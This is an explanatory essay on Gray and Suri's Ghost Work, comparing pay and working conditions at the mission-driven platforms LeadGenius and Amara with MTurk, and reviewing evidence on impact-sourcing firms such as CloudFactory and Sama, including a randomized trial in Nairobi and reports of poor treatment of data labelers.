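# Siddharth Suri and Mary L. Gray on mission-driven platforms: LeadGenius, Amara and CloudFactory

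## What did Gray and Suri study, and what is a double bottom line?

*Ghost Work: How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass* is a 2019 book by Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri about people who do paid tasks through software, often without the customer knowing that a person took part. Both were senior researchers at Microsoft Research when it came out. Gray is an anthropologist, and Suri is a computational social scientist who runs experiments on human behavior online. The chapter "The Double Bottom Line" describes two organizations that set a social goal for their workers alongside their revenue goal: LeadGenius, a startup that finds sales leads for other businesses, and Amara, a nonprofit that captions and translates video.

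In *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, Gray and Suri define ghost work as labor conditions that "fail to see or intentionally devalue" what people contribute. The term therefore refers to how people work, not to particular tasks. They consider task-based work neither good nor bad in itself, but say it easily becomes ghost work when the people doing it are ignored. They do not always keep to this definition, since elsewhere in the book they call all four services they studied, including LeadGenius and Amara, "ghost work platforms".

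On-demand platforms are websites or software services that find workers, assign and check their tasks, and pay them. They rely on the application programming interface (API), a set of instructions through which one program calls on another. On these platforms, a program can use an API to call on a person instead. Gray and Suri (2019) illustrate this with an imagined ride in Chicago. An Uber driver has shaved off his beard, so his identity-check selfie no longer matches the photo on file, and Uber's software suspends his account. The software sends both pictures to CrowdFlower, an on-demand platform. A woman in Hyderabad accepts the job, compares the two faces while a timer runs down, and clicks "okay". Uber reactivates the driver's account as he reaches the curb. If the woman's answer passes a check, she is paid within minutes. If it fails, or if the timer runs out first, she gets nothing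 and has no real means of complaint. Gray and Suri estimate that such identity checks occur in about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or some 13,000 a day. They pieced the example together from time spent with workers like her, and never watched this exchange itself.

### The study and its four platforms

Suri came to the subject as a customer of sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an open marketplace for small paid tasks. In 2008, he and his colleagues at Yahoo! Research turned to these sites for experiments on cooperation because they had no undergraduates to recruit, he told GeekWire. When he lectured on this kind of work, audiences kept asking who the workers were. He told Fordham Law News that he could give only an average age and say that most were women. Gray suggested that they find a fuller answer.

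The research began in 2013 and ran for five years in the United States and India, the two countries with the largest pools of on-demand workers. The team conducted more than 200 interviews, many of them in workers' homes, and collected tens of thousands of survey responses. It also ran dozens of behavioral experiments and network analyses. For one of these, the researchers posted a task on MTurk in which workers reported where they lived. According to Ghost Work (2019), 4,856 people completed it over five weeks in the spring of 2014. The team tracked how many had found the task through an online forum and how many by searching the site, which gave a measure of how much workers told one another about jobs.

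Gray and Suri chose four platforms to study. MTurk was among the first commercial services of its kind and set the pattern for later ones. The Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) is the internal platform of Microsoft, their employer, and represents similar systems at other large technology companies. They included LeadGenius and Amara partly because the tasks there are more complex, and partly to show "how much companies can play a role in designing better conditions". Because Gray and Suri chose these two for those reasons, their study can show that better conditions are possible, but not how often companies with a social mission provide them.

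For the chapter on workers' motives, Gray and Suri drew on interviews and 1,729 completed surveys. *More Than Money* (Chen, Suri and Gray, 2019) analyzes the surveys in detail. The survey ran from December 2013, when it opened on MTurk, to July 2015, when it closed on Microsoft's platform, UHRS. Of the respondents, 1,144 (about two thirds) used UHRS, 451 used MTurk, 174 (about a tenth) used LeadGenius and 167 (also about a tenth) used Amara. These add up to more than 1,729, presumably because some people used several platforms.

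Recruitment also differed. At LeadGenius and Amara, the operators circulated the link by email, newsletter and message board, and told workers that they would be paid and that managers would not see their answers. People who had given up on either platform were probably not reading those messages. For the interviews at Amara, Tran (2019) says in *Amara and "Ghost Work"*, a post on Amara's blog from the day the book appeared, that Gray and Suri met a "significant number" of its linguists face to face, but she gives no figure.

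### Conditions on the open market

MTurk provides the baseline for judging LeadGenius and Amara. Gray and Suri estimate that only 4 percent of its workers earn more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. The estimate probably comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017), which recorded 2,676 workers performing 3.8 million tasks and found the same 4 percent and a median wage of about $2 an hour. The average requester (a person or firm posting a task) paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted much more of the work. The result also depends on how researchers count unpaid time, such as time spent looking for tasks. Joan, a Houston woman who labels pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive, needed years of practice to reach her average of about $40 for a ten-hour day.

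The $7.25 line is the US minimum wage, but many of the workers are in India. Kumuda, a 34-year-old in Chennai whose biggest source of income is MTurk, earns nearly 25,000 rupees (about $350) a month. Someone on the US minimum wage would earn that in 48 hours of work, but it makes Kumuda the highest earner in her town.

In a 2016 national survey that Gray and Suri ran with the Pew Research Center, 30 percent of gig workers reported not getting paid at least once for work they had done. Pew's count of gig workers that year included people doing tasks offline as well as online, so the figure likely covers much more than platforms like MTurk. Nonpayment also happens outside platforms. Gray and Suri cite a 2015 finding by the Freelancers Union, an American membership organization, that 70 percent of freelancers had gone unpaid by at least one client.

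Gray and Suri see ghost work as different because the worker has nobody to turn to. A freelancer with an unpaid invoice can usually call or email someone at the company. Gray and Suri met platform workers in both countries who had lost their accounts and their final pay with no explanation and no chance to appeal. The legal scholar Matt Bodie, reviewing the book in Jotwell, also points to automated dismissals and refusals of payment that workers cannot contest. Bargaining power on MTurk is also uneven, because a tenth of the requesters post 98 to 99 percent of the tasks.

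UHRS differs from MTurk mainly in that workers join through outside vendors instead of an open market. More than 85 percent of them hold at least a bachelor's degree. Kala, who trained as an electrical engineer and works from her bedroom in Bangalore, usually cannot find enough tasks on UHRS to fill more than 15 hours a week. For others, the platform has been a way back into work. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi, lost the use of his legs in an accident and spent a year being rejected for jobs. UHRS shows requesters little or nothing about him, so they cannot easily turn him down for his disability. Gray and Suri note that the same design lets requesters forget they are hiring a person.

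### Why a few people do most of the work

On all four platforms, a small core of workers does most of the tasks. Gray and Suri compare this to the 80/20 rule, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who observed that 20 percent of Italy's population owned 80 percent of its land. The split varies with how hard a platform tries to keep workers. At Amara, 10 to 20 percent of the people affiliated with it do 80 to 90 percent of the work.

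Gray and Suri sort workers into three groups. "Always-on" workers, like Joan, have turned task work into a full-time job. "Regulars" are familiar with the platforms but work intermittently, between classes or around another job. "Experimentalists" try a platform, and most of them leave. Justin, a stay-at-home father, left MTurk within a month and called it exploitative.

The lopsided pattern results from how these platforms take people on. A conventional employer selects a limited number of workers and expects each to work set hours. An on-demand platform lets almost anyone open an account, sets few or no hours, and often gives tasks to whoever claims them first. Most newcomers then find the work hard to learn. They cannot tell which of thousands of tasks are worth their time, or they misread unclear instructions and lose their pay. Those who stay have usually learned to find good tasks quickly,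 need to control their own schedules, and have family or friends who support them.

Platforms profit from all three groups. The core guarantees that the work gets done, the regulars fill the gaps, and even dormant accounts add to the head count a platform can advertise to customers. The arrangement disadvantages workers because people who share no workplace, hours or professional identity are hard to organize, and requesters can generally find someone willing to do the job for less.

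### What the workers wanted

The survey asked people their main reason for doing this work. Depending on the platform, 46 to 71 percent said it was to earn money. The rest gave reasons that the researchers group as self-improvement (gaining experience or learning a skill) or self-determination (using spare time or being their own boss).

Chen and colleagues then tested how these motives related to the choice of platform. In the table, an odds ratio of 2 means that people who gave that motive had twice the odds of working on the platform as people who put money first. The last column compares the weekly hours that each platform's users spent on on-demand work, on any platform, with the hours of otherwise similar respondents who did not use that platform. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

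| Platform | Odds ratio: self-determination first | Odds ratio: self-improvement first | Difference in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 0.45* | 0.91 | +6.9* |
| UHRS | 2.55* | 0.86 | −0.8 |
| LeadGenius | 0.75 | 0.98 | +9.4* |
| Amara | 1.31 | 3.93* | −9.7* |

The two mission-driven platforms differed in their users' motives and hours. Amara users tended to want to learn and worked relatively few hours. LeadGenius users worked long weeks, perhaps partly because the company sets a weekly minimum, and their motives did not differ detectably from those of other respondents. Chen and colleagues had no causal data, so they cannot tell whether a platform attracts people with a given motive or fosters it in those who join. The survey also offered a sixth answer, "to have a sense of purpose", but the researchers left it out of the analysis because so few people chose it.

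The interviews include examples of these preferences. Lalitha, a mother of two in Hyderabad, turned down a promotion at LeadGenius because it would have committed her to night and weekend shifts. Carmela, an aspiring choreographer in Chicago, captions and translates for Amara although she could earn more in less time promoting brands at corporate events. She can do the work while traveling, and she cares about it.

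Respondents who were younger, were better educated or had other household income were more likely to put something ahead of money, and Chen and colleagues read this as a sign of having other ways to earn. They reject the inference that workers who value flexibility or learning will accept lower pay in return. They write that motives should not set prices and that a fair wage is integral to dignified work, with learning and control of one's time coming on top of it.

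### The second bottom line

The bottom line of a business is its profit or loss, the last figure on its income statement. A business with a double bottom line also judges itself by its social effect. Gray and Suri describe LeadGenius and Amara as aspiring to "exceptional fiscal gains and positive social impact", by which they largely mean impact on the platforms' own workers. Social impact, unlike profit, has no agreed unit, and Gray and Suri don't define one. The practical things to check are therefore pay, whether payment is reliable, and whether workers have a person to appeal to, a chance to learn and control over their hours.

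The chapter is the book's sixth and the last before its conclusion. Earlier chapters describe the harms of ghost work, why people put up with them, and how workers help one another, mostly without pay, to find and complete tasks. Gray and Suri set out two ways forward in a passage early in this chapter, quoted by the StoryGraph reviewer wilte. The law could hold companies responsible as employers for the workers they use, or workers could keep relying on each other and on well-meaning firms. Gray and Suri suspect that there are other options, and propose to look for them by seeing "how far intentional design focused on both profit and worker experience takes us".

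Gray and Suri's first case is LeadGenius. They write that its design treats workers' wish to control their time, tasks and choice of colleagues "as features rather than bugs", according to an excerpt that a reader posted on Douban, a Chinese book site.

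## How did LeadGenius and Amara pay and treat their workers?

### From phone work to sales leads

LeadGenius began as MobileWorks, a project that Anand Kulkarni, Prayag Narula and two other founders developed in a social enterprise workshop at the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted to know why poor people could not use sites like MTurk to earn their way out of poverty. In Xconomy's *Can Crowdsourcing Make a Dent in Unemployment?* (2011), an interview on a technology news site, Kulkarni said it was because people did not understand the tasks and did not have computers. MobileWorks therefore broke the work into pieces that fit on a phone. About 30 percent of its workers used basic Nokia phones with a $1-a-month data plan. They tagged images, proofread articles and read handwriting that software could not.

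According to the part of the book's chapter posted on Douban, the founders recruited their first workers in 2010 from among Narula's cousins, uncles and aunts in Uttam Nagar, Delhi. They wanted people who already knew one another because they expected such a group to do better work than strangers working alone.

Kulkarni told Xconomy that the average member worked about three hours a day and earned about $1.50 an hour. He said members had made $2 to $3 a day before joining and typically made $4 to $5 afterwards. Three hours at $1.50 comes to $4.50, so the later figure appears to cover MobileWorks earnings alone. If so, income roughly doubled for someone who gave up other work to join, and rose by more for someone who kept it. These figures come from a founder speaking just after a fundraising round. The hourly rate is also lower than the median of about $2 that Hara and colleagues later measured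 on MTurk, although MobileWorks hired in India and Pakistan, where a dollar buys more than in the United States.

The company based its idea of fair pay on local wages. Vakharia and Lease (2013), in *Beyond AMT*, a comparison of seven crowd-work platforms, report that MobileWorks set task prices from local hourly wages and aimed to match or beat the market. They relied partly on what the platforms published about themselves, so this is evidence of the company's policy, not of what workers earned. Under the policy, pay would vary greatly by country. Kulkarni hoped to pay American workers at least the federal minimum of $7.25, nearly five times the $1.50 average. Some Americans wrote asking to join at the Indian rate, but he said the company would never agree.

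He also had a business reason for paying fairly. He told Xconomy that workers who earn a decent wage are much less likely to send in junk. The founders had planned phone work as a sideline, something to do on the bus, and at first they tried to limit people to two or three hours a day. Some were working eight to ten. When the company asked why, they explained that they could not take jobs outside the home or were caring for elderly parents, and the company let them continue. Kulkarni's typical example was a housewife in Pakistan. The company listened to its workers here, but as a result some came to depend on a job that its founders had designed to be supplementary.

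### How a campaign runs

MobileWorks later became LeadGenius and took up more complex work. In a 2019 talk at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, Gray explained the business using the example of a company that sells air conditioners. Software can collect a list of names and contact details from the web, but the company will sell more if it knows which person in an office to call. LeadGenius pays people, whom it calls researchers, to make the list more useful.

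LeadGenius posts new customer projects, called campaigns, on a weekly message board, and researchers opt in to the ones they want. The company builds each team around the campaign's subject so that it can use people's interests as well as their track records. For example, Gray and Suri say that a sports fan might do very well at finding buyers for software that tracks fantasy sports leagues.

Each team combines newcomers with experienced researchers, which the founders call scaffolding. The newcomers ask questions and offer new ways to look at the problem, and the experienced researchers consolidate what they know by explaining it. A junior manager oversees the team and answers questions. Team members evaluate the prospects and check one another's work. If they have too little information on a lead to pass it to the customer, they decide together what to do next.

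LeadGenius has workers in 45 countries. It groups its teams by country and puts a local junior manager in charge of each. It also built its own chat tools when many competitors assumed that communication among workers was bad for business. The chapter excerpt on Douban contrasts this approach with open marketplaces such as MTurk and Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, where people compete for jobs and can drive down one another's pay.

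The clearest financial difference from MTurk is that LeadGenius paid workers for helping others, which experienced MTurk workers do unpaid. It paid them to mentor, support a team, and hire and train new workers. It also gave them software for this work and, in some cases, a technology budget. Narula told Gray and Suri that this kept workers with the company longer, and that results improved as the company gave them more tools. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible, since the company saves the cost of training a replacement for each researcher who stays.

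### Wages, hours and promotion

LeadGenius set a minimum wage with conditions, which Gray and Suri list in their reader's guide. New researchers started on a 90-day trial. Those who passed had to log in and stay connected to their team for at least 20 hours a week. If they consistently arrived on time for their shifts, their hourly pay rose automatically by 8 percent.

Gray and Suri do not give the amount of the minimum wage in the guide, or an hourly rate for LeadGenius in their chapter on workers' motives, so it is difficult to compare the company's pay with a local salary or with what a skilled worker could make on MTurk. Even a low hourly minimum helps workers, because it keeps them from spending an hour on a task and earning almost nothing, as is common on MTurk. The 8 percent raise was modest, since it would have added 12 cents an hour to the old MobileWorks average of $1.50.

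According to the guide, more than 60 percent of LeadGenius workers relied on both the platform and at least one other source of income to meet their basic needs. For most of the workforce, the pay was necessary but not enough to live on. The figure does not show how many of the rest lived on LeadGenius alone and how many did not need the money. Almost three quarters of LeadGenius workers also used at least one other on-demand platform. By the company's own count, one in three supported a household of three or more.

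These workers differed from the people MobileWorks had set out to reach. About 70 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, 84.5 percent were between 18 and 37 years old, and 49 percent were women. A business that needs people to judge sales prospects in English is likely to recruit from a more educated group than one that needs people to read handwriting on a phone, though graduates in India and elsewhere can also be short of work.

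Zaffar, a LeadGenius worker, left for more than a month to look after his mother, who had been in an accident. Gray and Suri use his case to show that the company expected people to move between full-time and occasional work. MTurk workers can also stop whenever they like, but at LeadGenius a team could carry on with the campaign, and the person had colleagues and a manager to come back to. This protected Zaffar's place, though not necessarily his income while he was away.

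Gray and Suri write that Danelle did tasks for LeadGenius when it was still called MobileWorks. She had finished the coursework and exams for a doctorate in biochemistry, and had met with sexism in the laboratory. She had two children, and online work suited her better. When the company raised a second round of money from early investors, it hired her as a salaried office manager, and she moved her family to Berkeley. She called it an incredible and inclusive workplace. Other hourly workers also moved into full-time jobs at the company's headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the number of positions there was limited, and few of the company's researchers, who were spread across 45 countries, could move to California to take one.

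Lalitha, the mother in Hyderabad, turned down a promotion to junior manager, a more accessible step on the same ladder. She had left a call center after she married, and chose LeadGenius so that she could work without a full-time commitment outside the home. She did the job well and enjoyed it, but she put caring for her children ahead of a junior manager's night and weekend shifts. LeadGenius offered workers both advancement and control over their time, but becoming a junior manager meant giving up some of that control.

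### Why the workforce moved abroad

LeadGenius offered these terms to few Americans. Gray said at Data & Society in 2019 that the company had moved almost all of its workforce outside the United States. It had realized that it could not legally have the work done in the US the way it wanted without formally employing the workers.

As early as 2011, Kulkarni told Xconomy that complying with labor regulations was the main thing holding MobileWorks back in the US, where he was eager to hire in San Francisco and in harder-hit cities such as Detroit. He said it was not yet clear how American labor law applied to crowd work. He criticized MTurk for paying less than any legal job by treating people as pieceworkers instead of employees.

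LeadGenius had shifts, weekly minimums, managers and a trial period. These features made it better than MTurk, but they may have added to its legal difficulty because they resemble ordinary employment. In the guide, Gray and Suri recall that the US tax authority audited Microsoft's use of temporary staff in the late 1980s and decided that about 600 independent contractors should count as employees because Microsoft entirely controlled their work. A platform that trains and supervises its workers is more exposed to such a finding than one that leaves them alone.

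LeadGenius could have responded by employing its American workers. Instead it moved the work abroad, which let it keep its team structure and avoid the cost of US employment. Wages were presumably also lower in most of the countries where it hired. The move shows that the company's social goal had a limit, since LeadGenius would pay for mentoring and provide a wage floor but would not take on the legal duties of an employer in its own country. Gray did not say when the move took place or how many Americans lost work.

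### Amara's volunteers and its paid service

Amara belongs to a nonprofit, the Participatory Culture Foundation, and began with volunteers who captioned videos for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers and translated them into other languages. One of their largest projects was the Open Translation Project of TED, which publishes TED Talks. Gray said at Data & Society that companies and other organizations noticed the volunteers and asked whether they could pay to have their own videos done quickly. The result was a paid service called Amara On Demand. Tran calls it the foundation's "sustainability program", which suggests that the foundation looked to it for income as well as for jobs.

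Amara's members could volunteer, do paid work or do both. Carmela, who grew up speaking Spanish, took community college classes in interpretation and translation, then subtitled TED Talks without pay for practice. She came across Amara just as it was starting to offer paid assignments, and moved on to paid work. The unpaid work, which she had chosen herself, trained her for it. The arrangement is attractive as long as members have a real choice. Someone who volunteers only in the hope of getting paid assignments later is in a weaker position than someone who volunteers because she likes the talks.

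Translators have a reputation for working alone, and Dean Jansen, who co-led the foundation, said at the same event that Amara wanted to change this. Amara gave its translators space to communicate, built tools for working on videos together, and kept asking what they needed to do better work. These measures cost a platform relatively little but address one of the main complaints in Gray and Suri's interviews, that people doing task work feel isolated and have nobody to ask.

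It is less clear how much say the linguists had over their pay. In the guide, Gray and Suri write that Amara "points to a possible future" in which a worker can set her own schedule and negotiate wages and a share of profits. Carmela's case shows that linguists could already set their own schedules, but Gray and Suri present negotiated wages and profit-sharing only as possibilities, and nothing in the guide shows that Amara's linguists had either. They also compare the teams at both platforms to cooperatives without a shared workplace or equal hours. The comparison fits how people worked together, but members of a traditional cooperative also own the business and vote on how to run it. Gray and Suri do not say in the guide that workers at either platform did either.

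### One member in nine

Amara On Demand started with about 200 members and grew to more than 3,000. In 2015 it covered its costs from earned revenue for the first time, and Gray and Suri attribute this to its success in selling customers on its double bottom line. A single year at break-even is a modest achievement, but it showed that some customers would pay for captions from an organization that made a point of treating its workers well.

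In an average month, Amara paid about 350 of its 3,000 members, just under 12 percent, for captioning and translation. Joining gave people access to the community, its tools and the possibility of paid assignments, but it did not guarantee an income.

The ratio has two possible explanations, and it is unclear from the figures how much each contributed. Many members may have been mainly interested in volunteering, or had other jobs and wanted only occasional assignments. Others may have wanted more work than Amara could find for them, especially in languages that customers rarely request. The 350 were not necessarily the same people each month, so the number who earned something over a full year could be much higher. A core of 10 to 20 percent of members, which would be 300 to 600 people, did most of Amara's work.

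### What people gave up to work for Amara

Carmela chose Amara over better-paid promotional work. She told Gray and Suri that promoting products was a dead-end job that left her feeling empty, and that teaching dance, her other source of income, tied her to a schedule. She said, "I'm living my ideal life," and was not using Amara to move on to anything else.

Gray discussed Carmela again in her 2019 talk, saying she wanted to take this account of an ideal life at face value while remaining critical of a system that could take advantage of Carmela's wish to do the work. A worker's satisfaction is poor evidence of fair pay. Carmela accepted a lower rate because she had better-paid work to fall back on, and a linguist without that alternative might view the same rate differently.

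Virginia had a master's degree in global affairs and wanted a job at the United Nations or a similar organization, but struggled to find an entry-level position. When Gray and Suri described her, she had been a project manager with Amara for two years. In that time she had improved her translation between Spanish and English and learned to speak decent Arabic and French. She compared the job to being paid to attend language classes, and expected to use what she learned at her next employer. Gray and Suri describe Carmela, but not Virginia, as giving up higher pay elsewhere. Virginia's role was also steadier than that of the linguists who waited for assignments, so her experience is a better guide to what Amara offered its core staff than to what it offered most members.

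### How the two compare

LeadGenius was the better choice for someone who needed regular money. It paid by the hour with a minimum, and a researcher who passed the trial could expect shifts every week. Amara members had work only when a customer ordered it in their language. This difference is consistent with the gap in weekly hours that Chen and colleagues found between the two groups of users. Gray and Suri do not report hourly rates for the two platforms, so it is unclear which paid more.

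Regular shifts made LeadGenius less flexible than Amara. LeadGenius researchers had to work 20 hours a week and could lose the raise by turning up late, while Amara linguists could ignore the platform for months. Zaffar's month away suggests that LeadGenius made exceptions in an emergency, but someone whose hours were unpredictable every week would have found Amara easier to manage.

Both LeadGenius and Amara gave workers far more contact with colleagues than MTurk did. LeadGenius went further than Amara by paying workers for the time they spent helping one another and giving each team a manager they could take problems to.

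Workers could advance at both LeadGenius and Amara, but few did. Jansen said at Data & Society that Amara's staff had grown from between 9 and 12 people to nearly 30 while its membership rose from 200 to thousands. Amara had one staff position for roughly every 20 members at the start and one for about every 100 by 2019. LeadGenius offered an intermediate step, the post of junior manager, which researchers could take without leaving their own countries if they could work nights and weekends.

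## What is known about CloudFactory and other impact-sourcing firms?

### CloudFactory in *Ghost Work*

CloudFactory uses teams of workers in poorer countries to do data work for other businesses. Gray and Suri mention the company but did not study it, so their findings about LeadGenius and Amara are not evidence about conditions at CloudFactory.

In the book's introduction, Gray and Suri list CloudFactory, Playment and Clickworker as competitors of CrowdFlower, the platform in their Uber example. They write that these companies offer their software to anyone who needs quick access to a crowd of workers. They mention CloudFactory's founder, Mark Sears, in the chapter on the double bottom line, when explaining why LeadGenius put its workers into teams. They write that LeadGenius's founders shared Sears's belief that people with support produce better work and are better off. They don't say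 there what CloudFactory paid or what its workers thought of it.

The comparison with CrowdFlower suggests that CloudFactory leaves workers on their own, while Sears's view of support suggests the opposite. Gray and Suri do not say which impression is closer to daily life there.

The bibliography in *Ghost Work* has no entries for CloudFactory or Sama (formerly Samasource), the best-documented impact-sourcing company. It also omits *Give Work*, the 2017 book by Sama's founder, Leila Janah. A longer research bibliography on the *Ghost Work* website includes a 2016 *Fast Company* article about Sama Group, so Gray and Suri had at least come across it.

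CloudFactory started in Nepal and later expanded to Kenya. Its stated goal is to connect one million people to work. How much that would help them depends on how regular and well paid the work is. Most of Amara's members, for example, had no paid work in an average month.

In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) name CloudFactory and Sama as AI companies that have adopted impact sourcing, outsourcing that deliberately hires people with few other job prospects. They did fieldwork only at Sama, and for CloudFactory they cite the company's own material. Sama is a useful comparison because both companies sell AI data work and operate in Kenya, but the comparison cannot establish what CloudFactory pays.

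### How impact sourcing works

Impact sourcing grew out of business process outsourcing, in which a company pays an outside firm to do routine office work. According to Muldoon and colleagues, this work first went to cheaper regions of the United States and Europe, and by the early 2000s better communications had allowed much of it to move to countries such as India and the Philippines. Later that decade, the Rockefeller Foundation and others began promoting the idea that outsourcing firms could reduce poverty by hiring people employers usually passed over. The foundation paid for reports and conferences on the subject.

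Janah helped the foundation develop the idea. She had seen outsourcing make billions of dollars for a few businessmen and wondered whether it could earn "a few more dollars" for the world's poorest people. She first planned a for-profit marketplace called Market for Change, but founded Samasource as a nonprofit in 2008. It later became a for-profit company but still describes itself as a social enterprise. Janah died in 2020.

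A typical project begins with a client, usually in a rich country, that needs a large set of data labeled. It might have thousands of street photographs and need every pedestrian outlined so that software can learn to recognize them. The client hires an impact-sourcing firm. The firm recruits people from poor neighborhoods, trains them and puts them to work in an office, which the industry calls a delivery center. Supervisors divide up the images and check the results, and the firm sends the finished data to the client.

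Unlike a worker on MTurk, an employee at a delivery center has a salary and a supervisor, so one rejected batch should not cost her a day's pay. But she gives up much of her control over her time. Entry-level staff at Sama's Nairobi center usually work one of three nine-hour shifts, which would not suit a parent like Lalitha at LeadGenius.

The geographer Nancy Ettlinger has criticized the use of online work to help poor countries develop. In *Paradoxes, problems and potentialities of online work platforms*, she argues that these platforms save firms unprecedented sums while making workers' lives precarious. Her criticism is aimed at crowdwork. A delivery center with employment contracts avoids some of this precarity, but not all of it, because contracts can be short.

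Clients also have commercial reasons to prefer managed teams. Muldoon and colleagues report that as AI companies need more complex and accurate labeling, they are moving work from open platforms to specialized outsourcing firms. A firm may therefore train and supervise its workers because its customers want fewer errors, whatever its social goals.

The contract price limits what the firm can pay workers, because it also has to cover supervisors, training and the office and, at a for-profit company, a return for investors. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, put average pay and benefits at Sama's center at $301 a month for about 22 nine-hour days. A raise of 50 cents an hour would add about $99 a month, or a third, to the cost of each worker. The company would have to charge clients more, cut other costs or accept a lower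 profit.

Clients may not agree to pay more. Muldoon and colleagues cite an Accenture survey in which companies that bought outsourcing ranked cost and quality first, with social responsibility secondary. Much of the work is easy to move, so clients can shift a contract to another continent over a small difference in price. Impact-sourcing firms win some business by accepting short or irregular projects that conventional outsourcers don't want. These projects provide work for people who need it, but they probably also make it harder for the firms to offer steady jobs.

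### A randomized trial in Nairobi

The best evidence that impact sourcing can help workers comes from a randomized trial at Sama. David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran it with the company. Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organization that carried out the study in Kenya, reports in *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* that the trial lasted from 2016 to 2020 and included 1,115 low-income young people.

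The participants had applied for AI 101, a free Sama course that ran five hours a day for ten days. It covered basic computer skills, data work and how to look for a job. Applicants had to be 18 to 35, have a high school certificate and speak English well. Sama recruited through community organizations in Nairobi's low-income settlements. About half the participants were women, the average age was 24, and 60 percent were unemployed at the start.

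Atkin and colleagues randomly divided applicants who had passed an online screening into three groups. The table compares each group's average monthly earnings about two and a half years later with those of the control group.

| Group | People | Offer | Earnings compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 281 | No course and no referral | – |
| Training only | 286 | Course, but no job at Sama | 15% higher, not statistically significant |
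| Training and job | 548 | Course and a referral to Sama | 37% higher |

People with a referral still had to finish the course and pass Sama's interviews to get a job. About half of the third group worked at Sama at some point, and 37 percent were working there when the researchers surveyed them. The earnings figure is an average over everyone who got the offer, including people Sama never hired, so the effect on those who got a job there was roughly twice as large.

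The group with referrals also had an unemployment rate 10 percentage points lower than the control group's and worked 22 percent more hours, or about six more a week. Those extra hours account for more than half of the rise in earnings, and higher earnings per hour account for the rest.

Women who got the training and referral earned 60 percent more than women in the control group, while men who got them earned 26 percent more than men in the control group. The trained and referred group as a whole also saved more and was more satisfied with life. People who had left Sama still had higher incomes, which suggests that working there helped them elsewhere or let them hold out for better jobs.

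After 16 months, people who got the training but not the job were doing somewhat worse than the control group, perhaps because they were holding out for digital work that they could not find. The men had recovered by the final survey, mostly by settling for work in other industries. The women still worked less and earned less than women who had never taken the course. The ten days of free training may have hurt them by encouraging them to look for jobs that were not available.

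*Digital Jobs Case Study #16. Samasource*, from the youth employment coalition S4YE, describes a related program in which Samasource taught online freelancing to people in regions with few suitable jobs. The trial's results are a reason to doubt that teaching digital skills is enough where few employers want them, although the trial did not test this program.

At 16 months, the group with referrals was about 30 percent less likely than the control group to answer the trial's survey, because its members were busy at work. The final survey is more reliable, with responses from around 85 percent of both groups. However, about a fifth of its interviews took place after Kenya introduced its first Covid-19 restrictions in March 2020, when the control group's income fell sharply while Sama's staff could work from home. Atkin and colleagues found similar effects when they excluded those interviews,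 except that the difference in weekly hours fell from about six to four.

The trial also measures how a Sama job affected the person who got it, not how many jobs the company created. If Atkin and colleagues had referred fewer people, Sama would probably have hired other applicants to do the same work. Average tenure in these entry-level jobs was 25 months, so the final survey came shortly after many people would have left, which is too early to show whether the benefits lasted five or ten years.

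### Pay and treatment at Sama

Atkin and colleagues call Sama's pay of $301 a month generous because it was about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Workers also received health care, a pension, subsidized meals and transport for night shifts.

Press coverage of Sama in 2023 was much less favorable. Muldoon and colleagues cite reporting by the journalist Billy Perrigo that Sama paid workers less than $2 an hour on content moderation contracts, which can involve reviewing violent or abusive material. Perrigo also reported that the work traumatized some of them and that the company victimized workers who tried to form a union. More than 150 workers have since agreed to form one. Disputes over pay and harmful content at Sama have also gone to court in Kenya.

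The two accounts of pay are compatible because the same wage can be well above the legal minimum in Nairobi, far below what the client would pay in its own country, and still not enough to live on comfortably. Including benefits, $301 for 22 nine-hour days is about $1.52 an hour, close to what MobileWorks members averaged in 2011.

In *Ethical AI*, a post on Sama's website, Gadonniex argues that workers in the AI supply chain should have dignity, a living wage and the chance to build a career. Expressing Sama's pay as a multiple of the minimum wage does not show whether it is a living wage. That would require comparing take-home pay with the cost of rent, food and transport for a worker and any dependents.

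The trial is harder to reconcile with the reports of trauma. The projects that Atkin and colleagues describe involved tagging and classifying images and preparing data for machine learning. Those tasks can be tedious, but they are very different from watching violent videos all day. The rise in life satisfaction they found is good evidence about the people in their study, most of whom probably did ordinary data work, but it is not a reason to worry less about content moderation.

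The complaints extend beyond one employer. The Fashion Law's *The Supply Chains Behind AI Are Rife With Ethics Issues* describes an open letter to President Joe Biden from nearly 100 Kenyan data labelers and other AI workers, who had done work for companies such as Facebook, Scale AI and OpenAI. They wrote that their conditions "amount to modern day slavery". The letter shows that workers for several clients have serious grievances, but not how common the worst conditions are, because people who sign such a letter are unlikely to be typical of the workforce.

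Muldoon and colleagues studied Sama more closely. In April and May 2023 they visited three of its centers in Kenya and Uganda, interviewed workers and managers, watched people at work and read company documents. They later interviewed a smaller group about harassment and gender discrimination. They report low wages, insecure work, tight discipline, and gender-based exploitation and harassment. Sama had taken some steps toward decent conditions, but they judged some of these steps ineffective and others outweighed by more harmful practices. They also found that the company used its reputation for ethical AI to attract investors, clients and office staff.

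These interviews could reveal problems that a phone survey about income would miss. But Muldoon and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not show whether Sama was better or worse than other employers open to the same workers. Atkin and colleagues had a comparison group but did not report on discipline or harassment.

Women gained the most from getting a job at Sama, and some of the women working there reported harassment. Someone who would earn much less elsewhere has a strong reason to put up with mistreatment, so the large earnings gain may be part of the reason women stayed quiet, although neither study tested this.

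### Does competition undercut the social mission?

Muldoon and colleagues blame the market for much of what they found. A firm that offers higher wages, longer contracts and better benefits has higher costs, so it either risks losing clients to cheaper rivals or earns less for its investors. They think there is a little room for a more ethical company, but they expect competition to keep pushing it to cut back on its social goals unless organized workers, campaigners or regulators counter that pressure. They particularly emphasize the role of clients, who could demand better conditions from their suppliers or be legally required to do so.

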